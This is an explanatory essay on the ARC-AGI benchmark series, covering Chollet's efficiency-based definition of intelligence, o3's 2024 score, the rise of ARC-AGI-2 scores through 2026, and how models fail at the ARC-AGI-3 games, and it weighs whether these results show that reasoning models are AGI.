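# ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as evidence on whether reasoning models are AGI

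## The ARC test, o3's score and Chollet's argument (2019 to early 2025)

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests of how well an AI system solves puzzles of a kind it has not seen before. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The puzzles require no language or schooling. An average adult can solve more than half of them, but for five years the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT did very badly. In December 2024 a new OpenAI model, o3, scored 87.5%. Some observers concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general mental ability of a person, had arrived or was close, but Chollet disagreed. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, later published two harder ones, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which AI systems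 at first failed badly.

The disagreement is partly about what reasoning models can do and partly about what "intelligence" should mean. Chollet had worked out his definition before reasoning models existed.

### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet criticized AI researchers for measuring progress by comparing machines with people at chosen tasks, such as board games and video games. Chess skill is a fair sign of intelligence in a person, who had to learn the game using an ability that could have gone into something else. It need not be a sign of intelligence in a machine, because developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training it on a vast number of examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of it being opened to the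 public, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores an action for every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, uses the action for the nearest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game.

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks relative to what it started with. The definition accounts for priors (built-in knowledge), experience (the practice the system gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the situations it is finally tested on differ from those it practised on). Roughly, each task contributes skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience, and a system's intelligence is the average over the range. By this definition, if two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get the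 same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new kinds of problems.

Chollet presented this definition as one that researchers could build a test on, not as the only correct one. The Foundation has since made it a definition of AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The Foundation rejects the definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, arguing that this measures skill.

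### What a puzzle looks like

Each ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The test-taker sees a new input grid and must draw the output, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and an answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong. Test-takers get two attempts (three in the original rules).

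Here is a small invented example, with R, B and Y for red, blue and yellow, # for grey and a dot for black.

```
Pair 1                  Pair 2                  Test input

R . . .     R . . .     B . . .     B . . .     Y . . .
. . # .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . # . #
. . . .  →  . . . .     . # . #  →  . . . .     . . . #
. . . .     . . R .     . . . .     . B . B     . . . .
```

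The grey cells fall to the bottom of the grid and take the colour of the marker in the corner. In the test input, two grey cells share the right-hand column, which happens in neither example pair. Most people would stack them, because solid objects do not pass through each other. That puts one yellow cell at the right end of the third row and two in the bottom row, each in its original column.

This common sense about solid things is an example of core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for the basic notions that humans have from birth or very early childhood: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet limited the puzzles to these notions so that people and machines would start with the same knowledge. Every task also has its own rule, and the Foundation keeps some tasks unpublished, so that neither a model nor its developers can prepare for them.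 *PotARCin* (2026) explains that, in the terms of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the demonstration pairs are the experience and the rule is the skill. "Acquiring a skill" here therefore means learning the rule of a single puzzle from its demonstration pairs.

Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public tasks and found lower scores. On the public evaluation set, the harder half, the average was 60.2% after two attempts and 64.2% after three. Yet 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person, even though only ten or twelve people tried each. "Easy for humans" can therefore mean that an average person solves about 60% of the tasks, or that nearly every task is solved by at least one person in a small group, and these are very different standards for a machine to meet.

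### Language models and reasoning models

A base language model learns to predict text from large amounts of it, then answers prompts immediately. Used this way, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-4o scored 5%. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled such models up by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 score from any method rose slowly to about 34%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) argue in *ARC Prize 2024* that these models fail because they relate a new situation to ones in their training data and do not adapt when they meet it. Chollet describes a model as a huge store of small programs. The model retrieves the program closest to the prompt and runs it, which works until a puzzle needs a program that nobody has written yet.

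Ryan Greenblatt's result from the same year complicates this. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the demonstration pairs, which raised the score from 5% to 43%. GPT-4o evidently had much of what the puzzles require but lacked, on its own, a way to try out combinations and check them.

Reasoning models provide something like this. OpenAI (2024) trained its o1 series to work through a problem in a "chain of thought" before answering, using large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. An early version, o1-preview, scored 18% on ARC-AGI-1. o3 appeared three months after o1-preview.

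### The o3 result

The Foundation tested a preview version of o3, now usually called o3-preview, on 100 semi-private tasks. These tasks are unpublished but are given to companies' models during testing. OpenAI asked for two settings, which differed in how many times the model worked through each puzzle. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the costs are estimates based on the later price of a related model.

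| Setting | Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

At the expensive setting, the model produced about 57 million tokens (word fragments) per puzzle. The Foundation had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but he guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model evaluating which looked promising. If he was right, o3 did in plain language much what Greenblatt's set-up did in Python, with the weakness that plain-language programs are not run to check whether they work.

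OpenAI told the Foundation that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks. That is permitted, since those tasks exist to teach the format and the core knowledge, but no one outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had not trained that model directly on ARC puzzles, but it was also tuned for chat and had less computing power than the earlier o3, so the drop could have several causes.

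### Who called it AGI

The first claim of AGI came before o3. In early December 2024, days after the full release of o1, Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI wrote on X that "we have already achieved AGI", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) quotes the post more fully. Kazemi argued that the models were better than most humans at most tasks, though not better than every human at every task, and answered the objection that language models only follow recipes by saying that the scientific method is also a recipe.

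When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, some people immediately asked whether it was AGI (Goldman, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, 2024). *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) compared o3's 87.5% with a human benchmark of 85% and concluded that AGI was now a matter of time. In early January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, which it defines as systems "generally smarter than humans" (VentureBeat, *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence*, 2025). Two weeks later, he told people to calm down about rumours that OpenAI already had it (Nolan, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, 2025).

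The economist Tyler Cowen wrote of the released o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he dismissed benchmarks and told readers to ask the model lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up note, reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he conceded that o3 could still fail simple questions but held that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. He did not mind if others chose not to call it AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, chose the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in many areas and unreliable in others, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted.

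Kazemi, Cowen and Mollick all argued from breadth of performance rather than from ARC-AGI-1 scores. By Chollet's reasoning, their evidence doesn't count for much, because a system trained on most of what people have written could have gained that breadth from its training data. Only Frazier and colleagues based their argument on the test score.

### Chollet's reply and the shape of the argument

Chollet wrote in the Foundation's post on the result, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet." Even at the high-compute setting, o3 had failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, some of them very easy for people. Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. The Foundation later estimated o3-preview's score at the low-compute setting to be about 4%. Chollet also wrote that AGI will be here when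 making tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible".

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. AGI requires learning to do new things about as efficiently as humans do.
2. The ARC tests measure that efficiency.
3. Current models fail these tests where untrained people succeed.
4. So current models are not AGI.

Anyone who shares Cowen's idea of AGI will reject the first step of Chollet's argument, and it is hard to see what evidence could change their mind. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a milder doubt, accepting that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubting that it is all there is to intelligence.

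The second step is weaker than the Foundation's publicity suggests. Chollet's 2019 paper listed the test's unproven validity as a defect, since nobody had shown that scores predict performance at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the tests measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. The meaning of "efficiency" had also shifted slightly. In 2019 it mainly meant performing well with little prior knowledge and practice. With o3 the Foundation began reporting dollars per task, which is easy to compare but measures something different. O3 saw the same few demonstration pairs as a person does, and the dollar figure was the cost of the computation it used to reason about them.

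By December 2024, untrained people no longer did better on average than the best model on ARC-AGI-1. On the public evaluation tasks, o3-preview scored 82.8% at its cheaper setting and 91.5% at its more expensive one, while online workers scored 60.2% with the same two attempts. Chollet's argument now depended on the few easy puzzles o3-preview missed and on a forecast about ARC-AGI-2, which had not yet been published.

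Chollet also treated failure on ARC-AGI-1 as stronger evidence than success. In a January 2025 statement preserved by Willison (2025), he wrote that failing the test shows "a near-total inability to adapt", whereas passing it shows only "non-zero fluid intelligence" and little about how close a system is to a human. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used the same reasoning against Cowen, arguing that the low score was clear evidence that o3 was far from AGI but that a high score would not have been evidence that it was AGI. The commentator compared this to hangman, since a model that cannot play it is not AGI, but one that can might not be either.

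Taken literally, that last part cannot be right. If failing a test lowers the probability that a system is AGI, passing must raise it, though the two shifts can differ greatly in size. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being AGI, an AGI would pass 99% of the time, and a lesser system would pass half the time. A failure would cut the 10% to about 0.2%, while a pass would raise it only to 18%. How much a pass raises the probability depends heavily on how often lesser systems pass. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of cheap competition programs, which no one considered AGI, could score 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks.

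Chollet's 2019 paper suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally call for human fluid intelligence. It also called this "highly speculative" and warned of unintelligent shortcuts. By January 2025 Chollet thought a pass would show less than he had once hoped, but given those early caveats, this was not a reversal.

Under the criterion about easy tasks, a single set of puzzles that people find easy and models cannot do is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but no score on any one set can show that it has, because somebody may still think of another. ARC Prize (2025) adopted this criterion as its measure of AGI when it launched ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the remaining gap between humans and AI "definitionally a moving target". By this measure, evidence for AGI would have to come from test designers trying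 hard to write such puzzles and failing.

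## ARC-AGI-2: from single-digit scores to saturation (March 2025 to December 2026)

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3's high score. The designers kept the format but changed the puzzles to defeat both reasoning models and programs that search blindly through possible rules.

### What the designers changed

Brute-force search through possible programs had solved more of ARC-AGI-1 than the headline scores suggested. The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved only 20% of the private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* notes that the entries together solved 49%, mostly by this method. More computing power could therefore raise scores on nearly half the test. The Foundation removed every evaluation task that a 2020 entry had solved. Its new puzzles each have larger grids, more objects and more concepts, so a search has far more combinations to try.

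To make the puzzles hard for reasoning models, the designers studied how those models failed. According to ARC Prize, the models could consistently find and apply a rule if a puzzle had only one or very few, but struggled when several rules interacted or a rule depended on context. So one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outline determines which side. In a third, each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver has to carry out every step in order.

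The models also had trouble with symbols, meaning objects that stand for something else. In the published task e3721c99, for example, the grids contain a key, made of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and other shapes that need colouring. Here is a much reduced version, using the same letters as the earlier example.

```
B B B . . . R R R R R
B . B . . . R . R . R
B B B . . . R R R R R
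. . . . . . . . . . .
# # # # . . # # # . .
# . . # . . # . # # #
# # . # . . # # # . #
# # # # . . . . # # #
```

The solver has to notice that the two rectangles at the top are a key, and then work out what they encode. Each grey shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so the shape on the left, with one hole, becomes blue, and the shape on the right, with two, becomes red. The hole on the left is bent and covers three cells, so a solver that matched holes by size or outline would fail. No leading reasoning model had solved the full puzzle by the launch. The models checked for symmetries and mirror images and recognised which elements were connected, but did not treat the coloured rectangles as having a meaning.

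### The human study and the first scores

To check that people could do the tasks, the Foundation tested 407 members of the public in person, in groups of up to 34. They had a short tutorial and earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. They came from many professions, and neither their jobs nor their experience with maths, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did. Between two and ten people tried each task, and the Foundation kept a task for evaluation only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

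The models did very badly. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0%. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.3% and OpenAI's o1-pro about 1%, and by May the released version of o3 had scored 3.0% at its medium setting. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores under 5% as mostly noise, so these figures are weak evidence of which model was better. The only sign that a model could do much better was the Foundation's estimate that o3-preview might reach 15% to 20% if it spent thousands of dollars on each puzzle.

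ARC Prize listed these numbers alongside a human score of 100%. That is the score of a panel, and it was guaranteed because the Foundation had removed every task that fewer than two people solved. The same table gives the average individual's score as 60%. As with ARC-AGI-1, the two figures are compatible. If ten people each solve 60% of the tasks, and chance determines who solves which, fewer than one task in 500 will have fewer than two solvers.

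The Foundation says it chose its rule because AI systems also get two attempts per task. This explains the number of attempts but not the pooling. *ARC-AGI-2* uses the panel to support a more modest claim, that people can solve every task without special training. The panel is good evidence for that claim but poor evidence for the slogan "easy for humans", because a typical person fails four tasks in ten.

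The individual figure also has problems. The study counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who briefly considered a hard puzzle and left to earn $5 on an easier one counted as having failed it. The success rate also varies with the counting method. It is 62% across everything tested, 66% for attempted test grids in the final selection, and 75% when the paper aggregates by task.

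The models of early 2025 still scored far below all of these figures. People averaged about the same on ARC-AGI-2 as on the harder public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, while o3-preview's estimated score fell sharply. The designers had evidently found something that people could do and models could not. But when the models caught up depends on the choice of human standard. They passed the average person between December 2025 and June 2026 but still haven't reached the panel's standard.

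### How the scores rose

The table below shows how scores rose. Contest scores are for the private tasks, and model scores are for the semi-private ones. Model scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
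| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | – |

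ARC Prize (2025) attributes much of the progress in 2025 to what it calls refinement loops. A system proposes a rule, tests it on the demonstration pairs, and uses the mismatches to write a better rule. It repeats this until the rule reproduces every demonstration output, and only then applies it to the test input. A refinement loop also makes use of programs that fail, whereas Greenblatt's method mainly kept the ones that worked.

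A loop can revise a plain-language description, as in the contestant Jeremy Berman's system, or a Python program. The company Poetiq put a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score from 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost. A loop can also revise the neural network itself. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, trained a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) further on each new puzzle's demonstration pairs before it answered.

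Commercial reasoning models do something similar within their chains of thought. On one ARC-AGI-1 task that both solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Longer chains allow more exploration and checking, even when a puzzle can be solved without it.

ARC puzzles suit this method unusually well because every puzzle comes with worked examples to check a rule against. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task when the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the task supplies feedback that the system can verify. They thought closing the gap between existing systems and the contest's 85% target was by then mostly an engineering problem, but closing the efficiency gap still required fundamental science and new ideas.

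The efficiency gap, at least in dollars, closed quickly. In December 2025, Poetiq scored 54% at $31 per task. Less than eight months later, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reported a score of 61.4% at four cents per task, compared with the roughly $17 per task the Foundation had spent on human testers. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in the December 2026 contest results, four teams passed 85% on the private tasks with open-source systems that run without internet access. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The Foundation had reserved that prize for a system that reached 85% within the contest's limits on computing power. Either the new ideas arrived within a year, or engineering was enough to close both gaps.

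### The scaling objection and the Foundation's reply

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize wrote that its tests expose gaps in capability that do not close spontaneously through "scaling up". The natural objection is that scores on a new test start low and then rise. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* projected half-mockingly in July 2026 that, if the line on the chart were extended "the way the AI guys like to do", ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year, as the earlier tests eventually were. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from 3% to 92.5% in fourteen months.

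This is a strong objection to the Foundation's claim that reasoning models as a type lacked something that only new ideas could supply, since the models that reached 90% are reasoning models too. It is irrelevant to the narrower claim that the o3 of early 2025 lacked an ability that people have.

It is less clear that "scaling" is the right name for what happened. On ARC-AGI-1, larger base models had helped much less than the new way of training did. The ARC-AGI-2 scores also don't show how much of the later rise came from more computing power and how much from better methods. In March 2025 those scores were all close to zero and showed no trend, so anyone who correctly predicted the rise at that point was relying on the precedent of ARC-AGI-1.

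The Foundation replies that the high scores mean less than they seem to. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model reasons well only in domains that its training covered thoroughly, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. They cite no experiment for the claim about humans, and it is too strong as stated, since people also reason better about things they know. A weaker claim, that people need much less prior exposure than models do, is more plausible and would support their argument nearly as well.

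This leads Chollet and colleagues to worry about a specific kind of contamination. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers. But ARC's secret tasks closely resemble its public ones, and the Foundation published 1,000 tasks for training alone. A model trained on many similar puzzles could do well on the secret ones without having seen any of them, and might still fail at other kinds of unfamiliar problem. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. Contestants do it openly. NVARC, for example, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which in the terms of Chollet's 2019 paper means gaining skill through more experience rather than greater intelligence.

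For the commercial models, the evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to those digits, but models receive the grids as arrays of digits, and the Foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours.

Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC material and recognised the format from the digits alone. This does not show that the model had seen any secret task, that Google had trained it on large numbers of similar puzzles, or that knowing the colours raised its score. The public tasks, which are meant to teach the format, had been online since 2019. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the effect helps. Researchers could test this by giving the same models equally hard puzzles in an unfamiliar encoding and measuring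 how far their scores fell.

Familiarity with the format cannot fully explain the later models' higher scores, because the format had already been public for more than five years when o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The later models must have gained something else, which could be practice on the new kinds of puzzle (examples were public from March 2025), better reasoning, or both. We cannot tell which from the scores alone.

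### Right answers and intended rules

An ARC score measures how many grids a model gets right. The model may get a grid wrong because it misread the input or reasoned badly, and it may get one right by using a rule the designer didn't intend. A refinement loop doesn't rule out unintended rules, because it accepts any rule that fits the demonstration pairs.

Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) examined both problems in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They tested models, including o3, on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles about basic concepts, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Given the grids as text, some models matched human accuracy, but their rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended concept less often than people's rules did. Given images, the models were much less accurate,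 but a substantial share of their rules were still right, so they had often found the rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning with text and understated it with images.

ARC-AGI-2 testing uses text, so the finding about shortcuts is the more worrying one for its high scores. There are two reasons to be cautious about that finding. First, the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. Second, ARC-AGI-2's interacting rules probably make it harder for a shortcut to get every cell right, though this is a guess until someone repeats the study with 2026 models.

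### Small solvers

Some systems built for little except ARC puzzles scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than o3 did. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than NVARC's model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal working values. In each of up to 16 cycles, it updates the working values several times and then revises the draft. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It looks for the most compact description of that one puzzle, and scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

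Case and Danger use no neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the grids, guided by pattern-matchers that encode core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, at $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

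AlexNot would therefore rank well above the released o3 by ARC-AGI-2 score, although o3 could write essays, debug software and answer questions on almost any subject. At least in this range, the scores do not rank different kinds of system by generality. Case and Danger argue that their result shows symbolic reasoning alone can have some fluid intelligence, and a variant of AlexNot rediscovers differential equations from data, so the approach is not limited to grids. Chollet's definition would give such systems credit for learning from very little, but ARC-AGI-2 covers only a small part of any range of tasks that could be called general.

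The small solvers' results are more useful for interpreting a score of 10% or 30% than one of 90%. Faisal reports that the strongest small solver in the 2026 contest results, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch that also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers ARC unsaturated, excluding language models and methods that depend on large amounts of synthetic data or on human-designed assumptions. This standard is close to what Chollet meant by efficiency in 2019. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is inconclusive by that standard because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice went into it.

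## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, and scores below 1% (July 2025 to May 2026)

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver everything at the start, including the goal, which is always to draw the missing grid. Outside a test, people facing something unfamiliar usually have to find out what they can do, what effect it has and what to aim for. The Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test this with small video games that come without instructions. It previewed the test in July 2025 and released it on 25 March 2026. Every leading model it tested at launch scored below 1%.

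### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require. Exploration is getting information by acting. Modelling is using what has happened to work out rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for without being told what counts as winning. Planning and execution is finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens. The earlier tests mainly required modelling.

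The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, though each game allows only some of these actions. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. A model is told which actions are available, that it is playing a game and that it should try to win, but not what winning involves.

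In one public game, ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object. The symbol doesn't match at first, so the player has to transform it on the way. A new player has to discover what the keys move, that the symbol can change, and that it has to match the object.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two of the games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

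ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The Foundation published 25, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are also harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The Foundation made these changes in response to the worry that models had practised on public puzzles that closely resembled the private ones. Such practice is now less useful, though a developer could still train a model on many invented games in the same format.

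### The 2025 preview

The preview had six games, three public and three hidden, and a 30-day contest to build agents for them. StochasticGoose, built by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It was a small neural network that learned during play which actions changed the screen, and then favoured those actions.

StochasticGoose, the winner, completed 18 levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game has 8 to 10 levels, so StochasticGoose finished at least 60% of the hidden levels. Its score was much lower because scoring compared an agent's number of actions with a human's, and StochasticGoose needed about 256,000. Another search program, Blind Squirrel, finished 13 levels in 109,000 actions and scored 6.71%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, finished only five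 levels but took under 12,000 actions and scored 8.04%.

The Foundation concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to win by trial and error. For the full test, it aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It allowed a higher rate on tutorial levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play wins about once in 355 attempts.

### How the scoring works

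The final scoring rule is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k:

```
Level score:  S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Game score:   the smaller of
              (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
              and
              (1×S1 + 2×S2 + ... + n×Sn) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

Total score:  the average of all game scores
```

Here h is the human baseline for the level, a is the agent's number of actions, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose an agent completes levels 1 to 3 of a five-level game and uses twice the human baseline on each. Each level scores (1/2)² = 0.25. The three levels carry 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 of the 15 units of weight, so the game score is 0.25 × 6/15 = 10%. If the agent had matched the human baseline on each of those levels, it would have scored 40%. Using even fewer actions would not have raised the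 score further, because the first of the two game-score expressions limits it to the weighted share of levels completed.

The 1.15 cap keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. The paper's formula squares the cap, which would allow a level score of about 1.32, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum as 1.15. The difference rarely matters, because extra credit on one level can only offset slow play on another level of the same game.

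Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Counting moves is closer to what Chollet meant by efficiency in 2019 than measuring dollars per task, because a player gains experience of a game by making moves. But RHAE only counts experience gained during the test, so two agents with the same score may have had very different amounts of practice in training.

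### The human study and the launch scores

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each one, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. Participants had about 20 minutes per game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score again describes a panel as a group rather than each person in it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of twelve finished sp80.

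The AI figure of 0.26% matches GPT-5.4's score in the launch results reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the paper gives different numbers for the same four models.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

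In between, the Foundation had changed the scoring, on 14 April according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The human baseline for each level changed from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed the level. The cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. The Foundation had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, which mattered a great deal when the baseline was a near-perfect run.

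This could account for Opus 4.6's gain, since a score can double if the median player needs 40% more actions than the second-best one. It can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell, because neither change can lower a score. Something else must also have changed. Perhaps the model was run again.

In any case, these differences are tiny. In a six-level game, the tutorial level is worth 1/21 of the score. An agent would score 0.50% overall if it completed the tutorial at human speed in about one game out of ten and completed no other levels.

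### Three ways of failing

In May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded games by two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The Foundation wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then had a person check the findings.

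The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. To copy a target picture in cd82, the player has to rotate a bucket the right way and dip it. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotates the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another action pour paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its guess that the object in the middle of the screen is the ball. The models kept acting on such guesses, which would have been harmless if dropped after a few moves.

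Sometimes a model won a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleports the character, which the level was forgiving enough to allow. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory of the game, while GPT-5.5 proposed more theories but often failed to commit to the right one. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly, then went back to suggesting that the game might be Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

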